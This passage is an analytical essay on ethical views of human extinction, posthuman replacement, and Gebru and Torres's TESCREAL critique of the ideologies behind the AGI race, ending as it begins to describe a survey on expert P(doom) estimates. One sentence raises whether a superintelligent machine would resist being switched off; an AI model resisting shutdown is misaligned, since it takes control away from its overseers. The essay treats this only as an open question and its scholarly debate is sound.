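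Benatar does not accept that conclusion. He distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and he allows only the second. His position therefore needs a rule against killing as well as a judgement about which state is better. Most pro-extinctionists have some such rule. Simon Knutsson, whom Torres counts among them, discusses what people with different views on extinction should do, and he explicitly excludes using nuclear weapons to try to cause it. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for killing everyone to protect the rest of nature.

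### Extinction without a catastrophe

Every comparison in the war example involves a great deal of killing, which makes it hard to tell what people think of the absence of humans itself. Suppose instead that everyone freely decides not to have children. Nobody dies early, the last people live comfortably, and after about 120 years no humans are left.

On an equivalence view, there is nothing bad about humanity dying out because everyone chooses not to have children. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counted only effects on people who exist, concluded in 1967 that humans have no duty to keep the species going. A pro-extinctionist would welcome such an extinction, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement recommends it under the motto "May we live long and die out". The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although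 he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy.

In practice the last people might not live comfortably, because nobody would be young enough to grow their food or nurse them. Benatar suggests that this might justify having some children, so that the population shrinks in stages, even though he thinks that being born harms those children. An equivalence theorist who worried about the last generation could support the same plan without accepting his argument that birth is a harm.

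Equivalence theorists disagree about a different thought experiment, in which everyone dies instantly, without pain or warning. For a follower of the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that death does not harm the person who dies, this would not be bad at all. But if an early death harms its victim by taking away years of life, as most people think, it would be a disaster with 8 billion victims. Equivalence theorists can therefore view extinction with anything from horror to complete indifference, depending on what they think about ordinary death.

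### Existential moods

The historical half of the book has a separate typology. An "existential mood", as Torres uses the term, is a set of widely shared answers to questions such as whether humans could die out, what might kill them and how soon. Torres counts five moods in Western history:

1. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, almost everyone assumed that humanity was indestructible.
2. The second law of thermodynamics then persuaded people that life on Earth must end eventually.
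3. After the Second World War, nuclear weapons made people fear that they might soon destroy themselves.
4. From the 1980s, research on asteroids and volcanoes suggested that nature could also do it without much warning.
5. Since about 2000, the suspicion has been that the worst is yet to come.

The moods describe historical periods, and people who share a mood can hold opposing ethical views. In 1874, Sidgwick published his remark about the greatest of crimes. Within a few years of that date, the German pessimists Eduard von Hartmann and Philipp Mainländer argued that an end to human life would be a release from suffering. All three belong to the second mood, but Sidgwick held a further-loss view and the Germans were pro-extinctionists.

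The evidence for each mood comes mostly from people who wrote books. Torres links the second mood to the decline of Christianity among the educated classes, so a farmer in the 1880s who expected the Last Judgement presumably still shared the first mood. The moods therefore describe what intellectuals thought possible better than they describe what most people felt.

### Further loss without utilitarianism

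People can hold a further-loss view without being utilitarians or transhumanists. Parfit thought his ranking would appeal both to people who add up happiness and to people who value the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* starts from the fact that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. Extinction seems different because nobody outlives the victims. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of happy lives that could otherwise follow. Others, including G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, think people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity.

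Someone can want to conserve humanity in this way without wanting more people or better ones, just as someone who loves an old forest can want it to survive without wanting as many trees as possible. Jonas's duty to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist is similar. Other further-loss arguments are about the past. Günther Anders thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would remember them.

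Fanciullo (2024) suspects, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, that most people would agree that extinction would deprive the world of a great deal of goodness. They disagree about what makes the future good, and whether it is only the well-being of the people in it. How much future goodness would be lost depends on the answer. If each extra happy life adds to the loss, 10¹⁶ lives make it enormous. But if the loss is, for example, that there will be no more music, it may hardly matter whether ten billion or 10¹⁶ people would have listened.

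Utilitarians fall into all three classes. Narveson held an equivalence view, and Sidgwick a further-loss view. Negative utilitarians, who think that the only duty is to reduce suffering, have a reason to prefer an empty world. Even total utilitarians become pro-extinctionists if they assume that future lives will on average be worse than nothing. The typology therefore does not sort people by whether they accept the techno-utopian approach, and dreading extinction for reasons beyond the deaths involved is only weak evidence that someone accepts the approach's three pillars.

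The three positions look exhaustive, because Being Extinct must be worse than continuing, better, or neither, but they can overlap. Torres defines further-loss views by the reasons a person recognises and pro-extinctionist views by an overall verdict. Someone might think that the end of friendship and music would be a real loss, but that the end of war and factory farming would outweigh it. That person would fit both definitions.

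The scheme classifies arguments better than it classifies the people who make them. In 2025 Torres claimed to be an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and not a pro-extinctionist, but also expressed sympathy with the arguments for both of the other positions. According to the publisher's summary of *Human Extinction*, Torres argues that extinction would be very bad under most circumstances but that the outcome might be good on balance. A strict equivalence theorist could not agree, because on that view the outcome is neither good nor bad.

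Other writers have still found it useful. Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a discussion of Todd May's *Should We Go Extinct?*, calls Torres's book "splendid". Mantella (2026) goes through its arguments to ask why people so often treat extinction as the "ultimate evil", and wants an ethics closer to present pain and the human condition. This challenges further-loss views more than the typology, because equivalence theorists already start from the suffering of living people. Mantella also lists the suffering of the last generations, alongside lost value and unfinished projects, as a reason for the terror of annihilation. In Torres's terms, that suffering belongs to Going Extinct, and someone concerned only with it can still be an equivalence theorist.

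### Replacement by posthumans or machines

The scheme has most trouble with people who would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if something better replaced it. To deal with them, Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction and describes three in Salon (2023). **Terminal extinction** happens if the species dies out forever. **Final extinction** happens if it also leaves no successors. **Normative extinction** happens if there are successors but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have. Machines that ran the world without being conscious might be an example.

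A person can then hold different positions on different types:

| | The species ends and nothing follows | The species ends and worthy successors follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Antinatalists such as Benatar** | Better | Not good enough, since the successors would also suffer |
| **Supporters of replacement** | A tragedy | Better |
| **People indifferent to the species** | A tragedy | Acceptable |
| **People who value *Homo sapiens* itself** | A loss | Also a loss |

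Supporters of replacement hold a further-loss view of final extinction and a pro-extinctionist view of terminal extinction. The label "pro-extinctionist" alone accurately describes their view of the human species' extinction, but it leaves out that they fear an empty universe more than almost anyone else does.

*A Tale of Two Extinctions*, which Torres published in Truthdig in June 2025, opens with a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He was an "efilist" (from "life" spelled backwards), one of perhaps a few hundred people who want all life to end. Torres argues that a second group of pro-extinctionists, in Silicon Valley, is much more dangerous because it has the power to act. Others in Silicon Valley are indifferent to whether our species survives once posthumans arrive, a view Torres calls "extinction neutralism".

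The evidence for the second group is uneven. The philosopher Derek Shiller clearly belongs in it, since he writes that "we should engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Torres also quotes Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as saying that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Those words come from *Life 3.0*, where the physicist Max Tegmark summarizes Page's position, and a person could agree with them and still want humans to survive alongside the machines. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports meeting many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. He adds that some of them think having human babies is unethical, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Lanier is in a position to know, but he names nobody, and an anecdote cannot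 show how common the belief is.

Other cases rest on inference. In a newsletter that Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes, Torres says that the hopes of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for uploading minds to computers are "kind of" a form of pro-extinctionism, and guesses that Altman would not object if digital posthumans took over. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Torres classes him as an unusual kind of pro-extinctionist who wants people to become a new species but keep their bodies.

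Torres places Ord somewhere between neutralism and pro-extinctionism, because Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres concedes that Ord never says the species should then die out, but argues that neutralism amounts to pro-extinctionism in practice. In Torres's view, posthumans would have better uses for the resources humans consume, and so would have good reason to get rid of humans.

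This inference holds only if posthumans care about nothing except the total. Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster assumed 10¹³ stars, so posthumans who left one star to humans would give up a ten-trillionth of the supply. If they gave even slight weight to a promise, or to a rule against killing, they would leave the humans alone. Torres's argument about the loss of control is better, because people are not safe when their survival depends on the goodwill of much more powerful beings, whatever those beings' philosophy.

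Torres also accuses Silicon Valley's thinkers of playing "sneaky language games", because they say they oppose human extinction but mean only final extinction. Dieguez (2026) repeats the point in a Spanish essay on people who count posthumans as part of humanity and so deny that they are planning its end. The term is ambiguous, and the public will probably take a call to prevent "human extinction" to be about the species. But the philosophers concerned were open about what they meant. Greaves and MacAskill state in their paper on strong longtermism that they use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth.

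Torres infers from Bostrom's wording that "humanity" would not be extinct if a hostile superintelligence killed everyone and took over. The wording does imply this, but Bostrom could still call the event an existential catastrophe, because his definition also covers the destruction of the potential for desirable development.

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how to prevent human extinction often depends on what "humanity" means, which depends in turn on what people value about humans. Someone who values reasoning or moral responsibility might see a machine as a successor, while someone who values human bodies and family ties would not. Both can say that they oppose human extinction, but each will think the other is wrong about what should be preserved.

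Torres's own objection to replacement fits badly with the equivalence view. Suppose everyone's grandchildren freely chose to become posthuman, and nobody suffered or died early. *Homo sapiens* would disappear, but on an equivalence view nothing bad would have happened. Torres can object that real posthumanists would not wait for consent, which is an objection to Going Extinct. But the Truthdig essay appeals to readers who "value our species" and think it should survive. That is a further-loss argument, much like the one Cohen and Frick make about conserving valuable things. Torres has elsewhere admitted to sympathy with a further-loss view called "humanism", and the case against voluntary replacement depends on that view.

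In July 2026, Torres wrote in The Nation that the "merge" with AI has already begun, and that many people are growing used to the push to digitise everything, including themselves. A gradual merger is harder to classify than a takeover because, if each generation accepts slightly more machinery than the last, there may be no last human or first posthuman. Two people who agree on every fact could then still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

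## TESCREAL, a grouping of seven ideologies

Torres's warning about people who would welcome replacement by machines is part of a larger argument Torres makes with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They say that seven ideologies form a single "bundle" that explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

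TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined it while Torres was curating a series of essays on eugenics for the magazine. They used it in a draft in 2023, and the journal First Monday published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, in April 2024. In it, Gebru and Torres make four main claims:

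1. The seven ideologies share founders, members and funders.
2. They share a vision of a technological utopia.
3. They descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century.
4. They drive the pursuit of AGI.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept some without the others. Old membership lists, for example, can show who belonged to which group but not what the members believed.

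### The seven ideologies

The letters follow the rough order in which the ideologies appeared.

- **Transhumanism** is the hope of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and an organised movement followed in the late 1980s.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised form of transhumanism. Its followers believed that intelligence, order and lifespans could grow without limit, and they wanted free markets instead of governments to steer the future. The name comes from "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy.
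- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people, at a moment called the Singularity, and that people should help to bring this about. Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, once predicted it for 2025.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, comes from a manifesto that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2010. He hopes that minds which have left biology behind will spread to the stars and re-engineer space and time.
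- **Rationalism** here means a community, not the philosophical tradition of Descartes. It formed around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members try to reason better by using probability theory and learning to notice their biases.
- **Effective altruism**, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, got its own organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, in 2011.
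- **Longtermism**, which makes the long-run future a key moral priority, took shape in Oxford in the late 2010s.

The list mixes different kinds of things. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities with thousands of members, longtermism is an ethical view, and modern cosmism comes largely from one man's book. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Cremer and Kemp's techno-utopian approach is a narrower cluster, although it includes total utilitarianism, which has no letter in TESCREAL.

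### Founders, members and money

The evidence that the ideologies share people is good as far as the leaders are concerned. Globaia has published a digest of the paper, with affiliations taken from Gebru and Torres's own table and notes. It names 18 people under the seven headings and connects twelve of them with only one ideology. These are the other six:

| | Transhumanism | Extropianism | Singularitarianism | Cosmism | Rationalism | Effective altruism | Longtermism |
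|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nick Bostrom** | × | × | | | | × | × |
| **Eliezer Yudkowsky** | | × | × | | × | | |
| **Ben Goertzel** | × | × | | × | | | |
| **Max More** | × | × | | | | | |
| **William MacAskill** | | | | | | × | × |
| **Toby Ord** | | | | | | × | × |

The digest is incomplete, since Yudkowsky is also a transhumanist, but nobody in it comes close to belonging to all seven ideologies. The connections depend heavily on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, without whom the seven split into four unconnected groups. More and Goertzel still connect transhumanism, extropianism and cosmism, and MacAskill and Ord still connect effective altruism with longtermism, but singularitarianism and rationalism are each on their own. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, would reconnect these groups.

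This doesn't refute the claim, since many real movements started with a couple of energetic people. But we can infer little from the overlap about people who joined later and never met either man. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said "I've never in my life met a cosmist", adding ironically that he is apparently great friends with them. If the head of the main rationalist website has never met one, the two groups cannot share many members. They could still share beliefs, though, because a person can want minds to spread through space without having heard of Goertzel's manifesto.

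Shared donors link the later movements more than the earlier ones. Globaia lists Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among the funders of rationalism. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds effective altruism through Open Philanthropy, which also gave millions to Bostrom's institute. Tallinn co-founded CSER, so the same donors connect rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of the Extropy Institute could take their ideas elsewhere when it closed in 2006, but that was three years before LessWrong started and five years before the Centre for Effective Altruism, so no donor could have supported all three organisations at once.

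### Shared premises and separate beliefs

In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius quotes Torres's description of the ideologies' common vision. In this vision, advanced technology will produce radical abundance, let people re-engineer themselves and become immortal, and fill the universe with trillions of posthumans. Torres writes that the most straightforward way to get there is to build superintelligent AGI.

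This is easy to document for the first four ideologies, because their definitions include something like the vision. Huxley wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and Kurzweil that "we will transcend our frail bodies". It is harder for the other three, since a person can try to reason well, give effectively or care about the distant future without wanting to be posthuman. For rationalism, the digest quotes the LessWrong team as saying that they mainly want powerful AI to turn out well. This shows that they take powerful AI seriously, but someone who doesn't want to live forever might also want that.

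Brennan distinguishes people's beliefs from the premises of the conversations they take part in. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet according to Brennan, both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. The concept of TESCREAL can likewise help outsiders see assumptions that insiders no longer notice.

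Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as though they held all of them. It is not unusual, for example, for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Gebru and Torres encourage this mistake by calling people TESCREALists if they appear to endorse "any or all" of the seven ideologies. By that rule, someone who donates a tenth of their salary for malaria nets and has never thought about posthumans could be a TESCREAList. Globaia is more careful, and warns in its digest that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all the views it describes.

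The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh go much further than Brennan in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, arguing that the acronym is a left-wing conspiracy theory and that it lumps together philosophies whose tenets are mutually exclusive. They returned to the subject in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times?*, which also covered what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would look like. Hughes himself is hard to place in the bundle because he directs an institute that combines support for human enhancement with left-of-centre politics, while the Extropians were libertarians.

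Some of the tenets do conflict. Extropians treated optimism as almost a duty, because they thought pessimism was self-fulfilling, and they distrusted governments. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s but now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone. Nobody could consistently hold both positions. But people can belong to one tradition and disagree about important parts of it, as Catholics and Protestants do about the authority of the pope.

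The charge that Gebru and Torres offer a conspiracy theory is weaker, because a conspiracy theory normally involves a secret plan, and they rely on manifestos, mailing lists and donations, most of which were never secret. Brennan makes the milder complaint that Torres makes ordinary activities sound sinister. Effective altruists raise money, advise one another on how to talk to journalists and try to influence governments, as members of most social movements do.

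Gebru and Torres therefore have much better evidence that the seven groups share members, at least near the top, than that they share a doctrine. People in the groups hold several premises in common and often read the same authors. Showing that they share a doctrine would require a survey of ordinary members, asking which parts of the vision they accept.

### Thought experiments and real decisions

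Torres argues that these ideas are dangerous partly by pointing to what they seem to permit. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, more people than there are atoms in the universe each get a speck of dust in the eye, and he argued that it would be better to torture one person. Brennan replies that Torres takes such examples out of context. Moral philosophers ask horrible questions all the time to find out where their principles conflict with their intuitions, and they mostly ignore the answers in daily life. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train" when they refuse to follow an argument to a repugnant conclusion.

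Brennan admits, however, that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of their philosophy, and that nobody has found a principled point at which to stop following its implications. This makes Torres's worry more reasonable than the rest of the essay suggests. The best-known crime by an effective altruist is the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned it and that every large movement includes some people who do evil things. One man's fraud is poor evidence about a movement either way, and learning more would require comparing wealthy effective altruists with other wealthy donors.

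Brennan also denies that longtermists neglect climate change because of their philosophy. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about one in a thousand. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8 million expected deaths even without counting future lives, and longtermists, who do count them, have reason to give the risk far more weight. Longtermists work on AI instead because they think it is more likely to cause extinction. Brennan concludes that the dispute is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

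This goes too far. As with Kuhlemann's two perspectives, someone concerned with living people and someone concerned with lost futures could agree about every probability and still disagree about how much to spend on climate change, because most of its likely harms fall well short of extinction.

Near the end of the essay, Brennan attacks Torres's own ideal society. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. This is a good question for Torres, but the answer would not affect whether the seven ideologies belong together.

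### Doomers and accelerationists

"Doomers" is a nickname for people who expect AI to kill everyone, while "accelerationists" want to develop it faster. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, became popular in 2023, partly as a way of mocking effective altruists for their caution. It has no letter in the acronym. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres nevertheless counts it as part of the bundle, for roughly these reasons:

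1. Effective altruists and accelerationists both want to colonise space and build a civilisation that spans many galaxies.
2. Both expect superintelligent AI to play a central part in getting there.
3. They differ mainly about timing, because many effective altruists think that society is not yet ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think that it is.

Torres compares the quarrel to a dispute within a family or between religious believers. In the religious comparison, the TESCREAL ideologies include promises of immortality, a heaven among the stars, and even a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble the Last Judgement. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise sees the two sides as sects or denominations.

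Some of the history supports this. Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of AGI, wrote in 2000 that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start the company.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adds that the threat of apocalypse gives people in the bundle a motive to develop AGI first. Someone who believes that a dangerous machine is coming anyway may want careful people to build it. This describes Anthropic quite well, since its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not focused enough on safety, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build the machine.

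Brennan told Religion News Service that the two camps differ on more than timing. In this account, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and end scarcity. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Asterisk essay, in which Brennan described Andreessen as assuming that the future would soon become very strange. If the later description is right, one of the most famous accelerationists does not even share the premises that are supposed to unite the family.

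Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, after "cyberpunk activist" and "embracer of variance". He may well have meant it as a joke at his critics' expense, so it is weak evidence of what he believes.

Open hostility between the camps is not strong evidence against grouping them together either. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Andreessen blamed what he called an apocalypse cult, while Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists. But people often quarrel most bitterly with those closest to them. Brennan, who compares the hostility to that between different kinds of Lutheran, concedes that rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are similar in many ways.

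Brennan also objects to Torres's claim that transhumanists like Yudkowsky favour extinction, calling Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people imaginable. The disagreement is partly about personal identity. If everyone uploaded their minds to a computer and their bodies then died, whether they had survived would depend on whether an upload with the same memories and personality is the same person or only a copy. Yudkowsky and Torres could therefore both sincerely oppose death and still judge this future in opposite ways.

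Grouping doomers with accelerationists is useful for some purposes but not others. Someone who doesn't want any posthuman future has reason to oppose both groups, because many people in each hope to reach one eventually. But the category is almost no help to a legislator deciding this year whether to restrict AI research, because it includes both people who want a worldwide ban and people who want no regulation.

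### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The first wave of eugenicists wanted to improve the human population, often by having the state control who could have children, and they used intelligence tests to sort the "fit" from the "feeble-minded".
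2. Huxley, who popularised transhumanism, was also president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
3. Modern transhumanism is a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancements for themselves.
4. Transhumanists founded or influenced the other movements in the bundle, which kept the fixation on intelligence.
5. People with these attitudes are now building AI systems that harm marginalised groups.

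Huxley clearly took part in both eugenics and transhumanism, but the later links vary in strength. Extropianism was a form of transhumanism, so that link is clear, whereas Ord and others came to effective altruism from work on global poverty. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres also traces the movement to Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century school whose members hoped to use science to raise the dead and settle space. Eugenics is therefore at most one of the bundle's origins.

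Messages from the Extropians' mailing list are part of the evidence that eugenicist attitudes survived. According to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence on the list in 1996, and other members worried that the media would call transhumanists racist. An essay in Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) begins with Torres's shock at finding a 1996 email by Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023. The messages are good evidence about several founders in the 1990s, but they cannot show how common such views are among the much larger number of people in these movements now.

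Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it. Many readers will still find it telling that he considered the question worth raising.

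More recent evidence comes from Cremer, one of the two critics who named the techno-utopian approach. In 2023 she described PELTIV, a measure of people's "potential expected long-term instrumental value" that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested. Candidates lost points for an average IQ of 100 and could gain points for IQ only if theirs was above 120, as it is for about one person in eleven. Work on poverty or climate change scored low, and work on AI scored high. PELTIV measured people's usefulness to the movement rather than their moral worth, but it did rank them by IQ, and within effective altruism, where the descent from eugenics otherwise looks weakest.

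In this argument, "eugenics" can mean forced sterilisation and other state control over who has children, voluntary enhancement, or the habit of ranking people by measured intelligence. Most of the horror people feel at the word comes from what governments did to people against their will. A couple who test embryos for a fatal disease are practising eugenics in the voluntary sense, and many people who would support them would be appalled by forced sterilisation. An argument that shifts from one meaning to another can make the couple seem guilty of coercion.

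The voluntary kind can still be harmful. If most parents who could afford it chose taller or cleverer children, other families might feel forced to do the same, and people might become less willing to accommodate those with disabilities. The University of Fribourg, which has published a series on the TESCREAL ideologies, asks who gets to decide what counts as an improvement and who would enjoy it. These are serious objections to transhumanism, and they don't depend on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

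An idea can be true or useful whatever its origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers now use those methods to detect racial discrimination in hiring, and Galton's support for eugenics does not make their results false.

Origins do matter if an old assumption still supports the present argument. A plan to select embryos for intelligence, for example, may depend on the belief that test scores measure how valuable a life will be, and the history of eugenics is then a good reason to examine that belief closely. Origins also matter when people have to take a judgement on trust, such as an estimate that AI has a one in ten chance of causing extinction, which nobody can check directly. If ten experts give that figure and all of them learned to think about the subject from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, their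 agreement counts for less than that of ten experts who worked independently. But it would count for less even if neither man had any connection with eugenics. Origins also don't determine whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, which depends on how such machines work.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It traces their talk of utopia and apocalypse to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on Earth. Even if this history is accurate, it doesn't refute their views, just as Huxley's presidency doesn't refute transhumanism.

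Gebru's own research shows a problem with the last step of the argument, from the builders' attitudes to harmful AI systems. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The software had one narrow task and was not an attempt to build AGI. Unrepresentative data and a lack of testing can be enough to produce a system that discriminates, even without an ideology behind it.

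The same study supports the paper's closing recommendation. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system that is supposed to know everything. Gebru and Buolamwini could measure the software's failures because it had a defined task. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for reasons that don't depend on the genealogy. It argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, and calls for more specific and more varied goals, set by a wider group of people.

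### Whether the bundle drives the pursuit of AGI

On its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and offers the paper as the answer. The institute also mentions Altman's talk of spending seven trillion dollars on AGI. Torres argues in the encyclopedia entry that the race for AGI emerged to fulfil the "cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

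People in the TESCREAL bundle helped start the race to build AGI. Goertzel popularised the term AGI and helped produce the first book on it, and Google's co-founder Larry Page hired Kurzweil. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism (EA), and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

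The founders' beliefs plausibly explain why these companies exist, but they explain less well why so many others now support the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* emphasises the role of the US government. It says that under both Biden and Trump, the government used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead, and that the belief that somebody will inevitably build AGI gave it an excuse not to step in. An official who fears China, or an investor who expects a large profit, has a reason to support the race without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

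Torres's account of the motive is also too simple. The encyclopedia entry says that people in the movement want to build AGI "as quickly as possible", as long as its builders can control it, because there can be no utopia without it. A transhumanist who hopes to escape death has a reason to hurry, but a longtermist has much less. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that future, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. Bostrom argued similarly in *Astronomical Waste* that safety should come before speed. Two of the seven ideologies therefore lead to different conclusions about how quickly to build AGI, which is the question the bundle is supposed to explain.

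Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He did not list them, but one obvious candidate is the research programme that began at Dartmouth College in 1956, whose organisers wanted to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. That was a year before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and three decades before an organised transhumanist movement existed. The ambition therefore predates Goertzel and others, though they may have revived it after many researchers turned to narrower problems.

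Lazar also said that there had been little serious intellectual engagement with the concept because Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answered that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement that is dangerous, powerful and often racist. Here Torres defends the tone but doesn't address the missing history. Frequent use also doesn't show serious engagement, since most people who use a label never test it.

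### How the term spread and changed

Journalists adopted the word "TESCREAL" before the paper came out. By June 2023, according to Truthdig, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated it. Dave Troy had by then presented TESCREAL in The Washington Spectator as an explanation of Silicon Valley's turn to the right. First Monday published the paper ten months later, so many readers saw the label before they could read the full argument for it.

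The term's meaning has widened since then. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris uses it for "crypto-authoritarian ideologies" and connects it with Bankman-Fried's philosophy. The Center for Genetics and Society shared an interview with Torres that ties the term to "human extinctionist preferences". Gebru and Torres have said that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency support TESCREAL ideals. This use is surprising because the label also covers people who donate to malaria charities. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan has described effective altruists' astonishment at being cast as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

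*Whose Safety?* applies the framework to the AI safety movement as a whole and argues that the humanity the movement promises to save does not include Black and other marginalised people. Part of this criticism would hold without the bundle. If a safety team tests whether a system can help build weapons but never checks whether it treats Black defendants unfairly, the team has left those people out, whatever its members think about posthumans. But the seven ideologies explain very little about the many people who work on AI safety for ordinary reasons, such as wanting software to do what its users ask.

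Neşe Devenot has taken the acronym furthest from its original subject, applying it to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as treatments for mental illness. Devenot argues that they want to profit from selling the drugs and to increase inequality. Gebru and Torres introduced the term to explain the pursuit of AGI, but a person could have those aims without any interest in AGI.

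## Surveys that sort people by their views of AI risk

Gebru and Torres grouped people using manifestos, mailing lists and donations. Researchers can also ask people what they believe and see which answers tend to occur together. This may reveal groups that nobody set out to criticise, but the results depend on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Well-known researchers' estimates range from roughly zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), and Field wanted to know why they differ so much.

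He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also paid for the survey.

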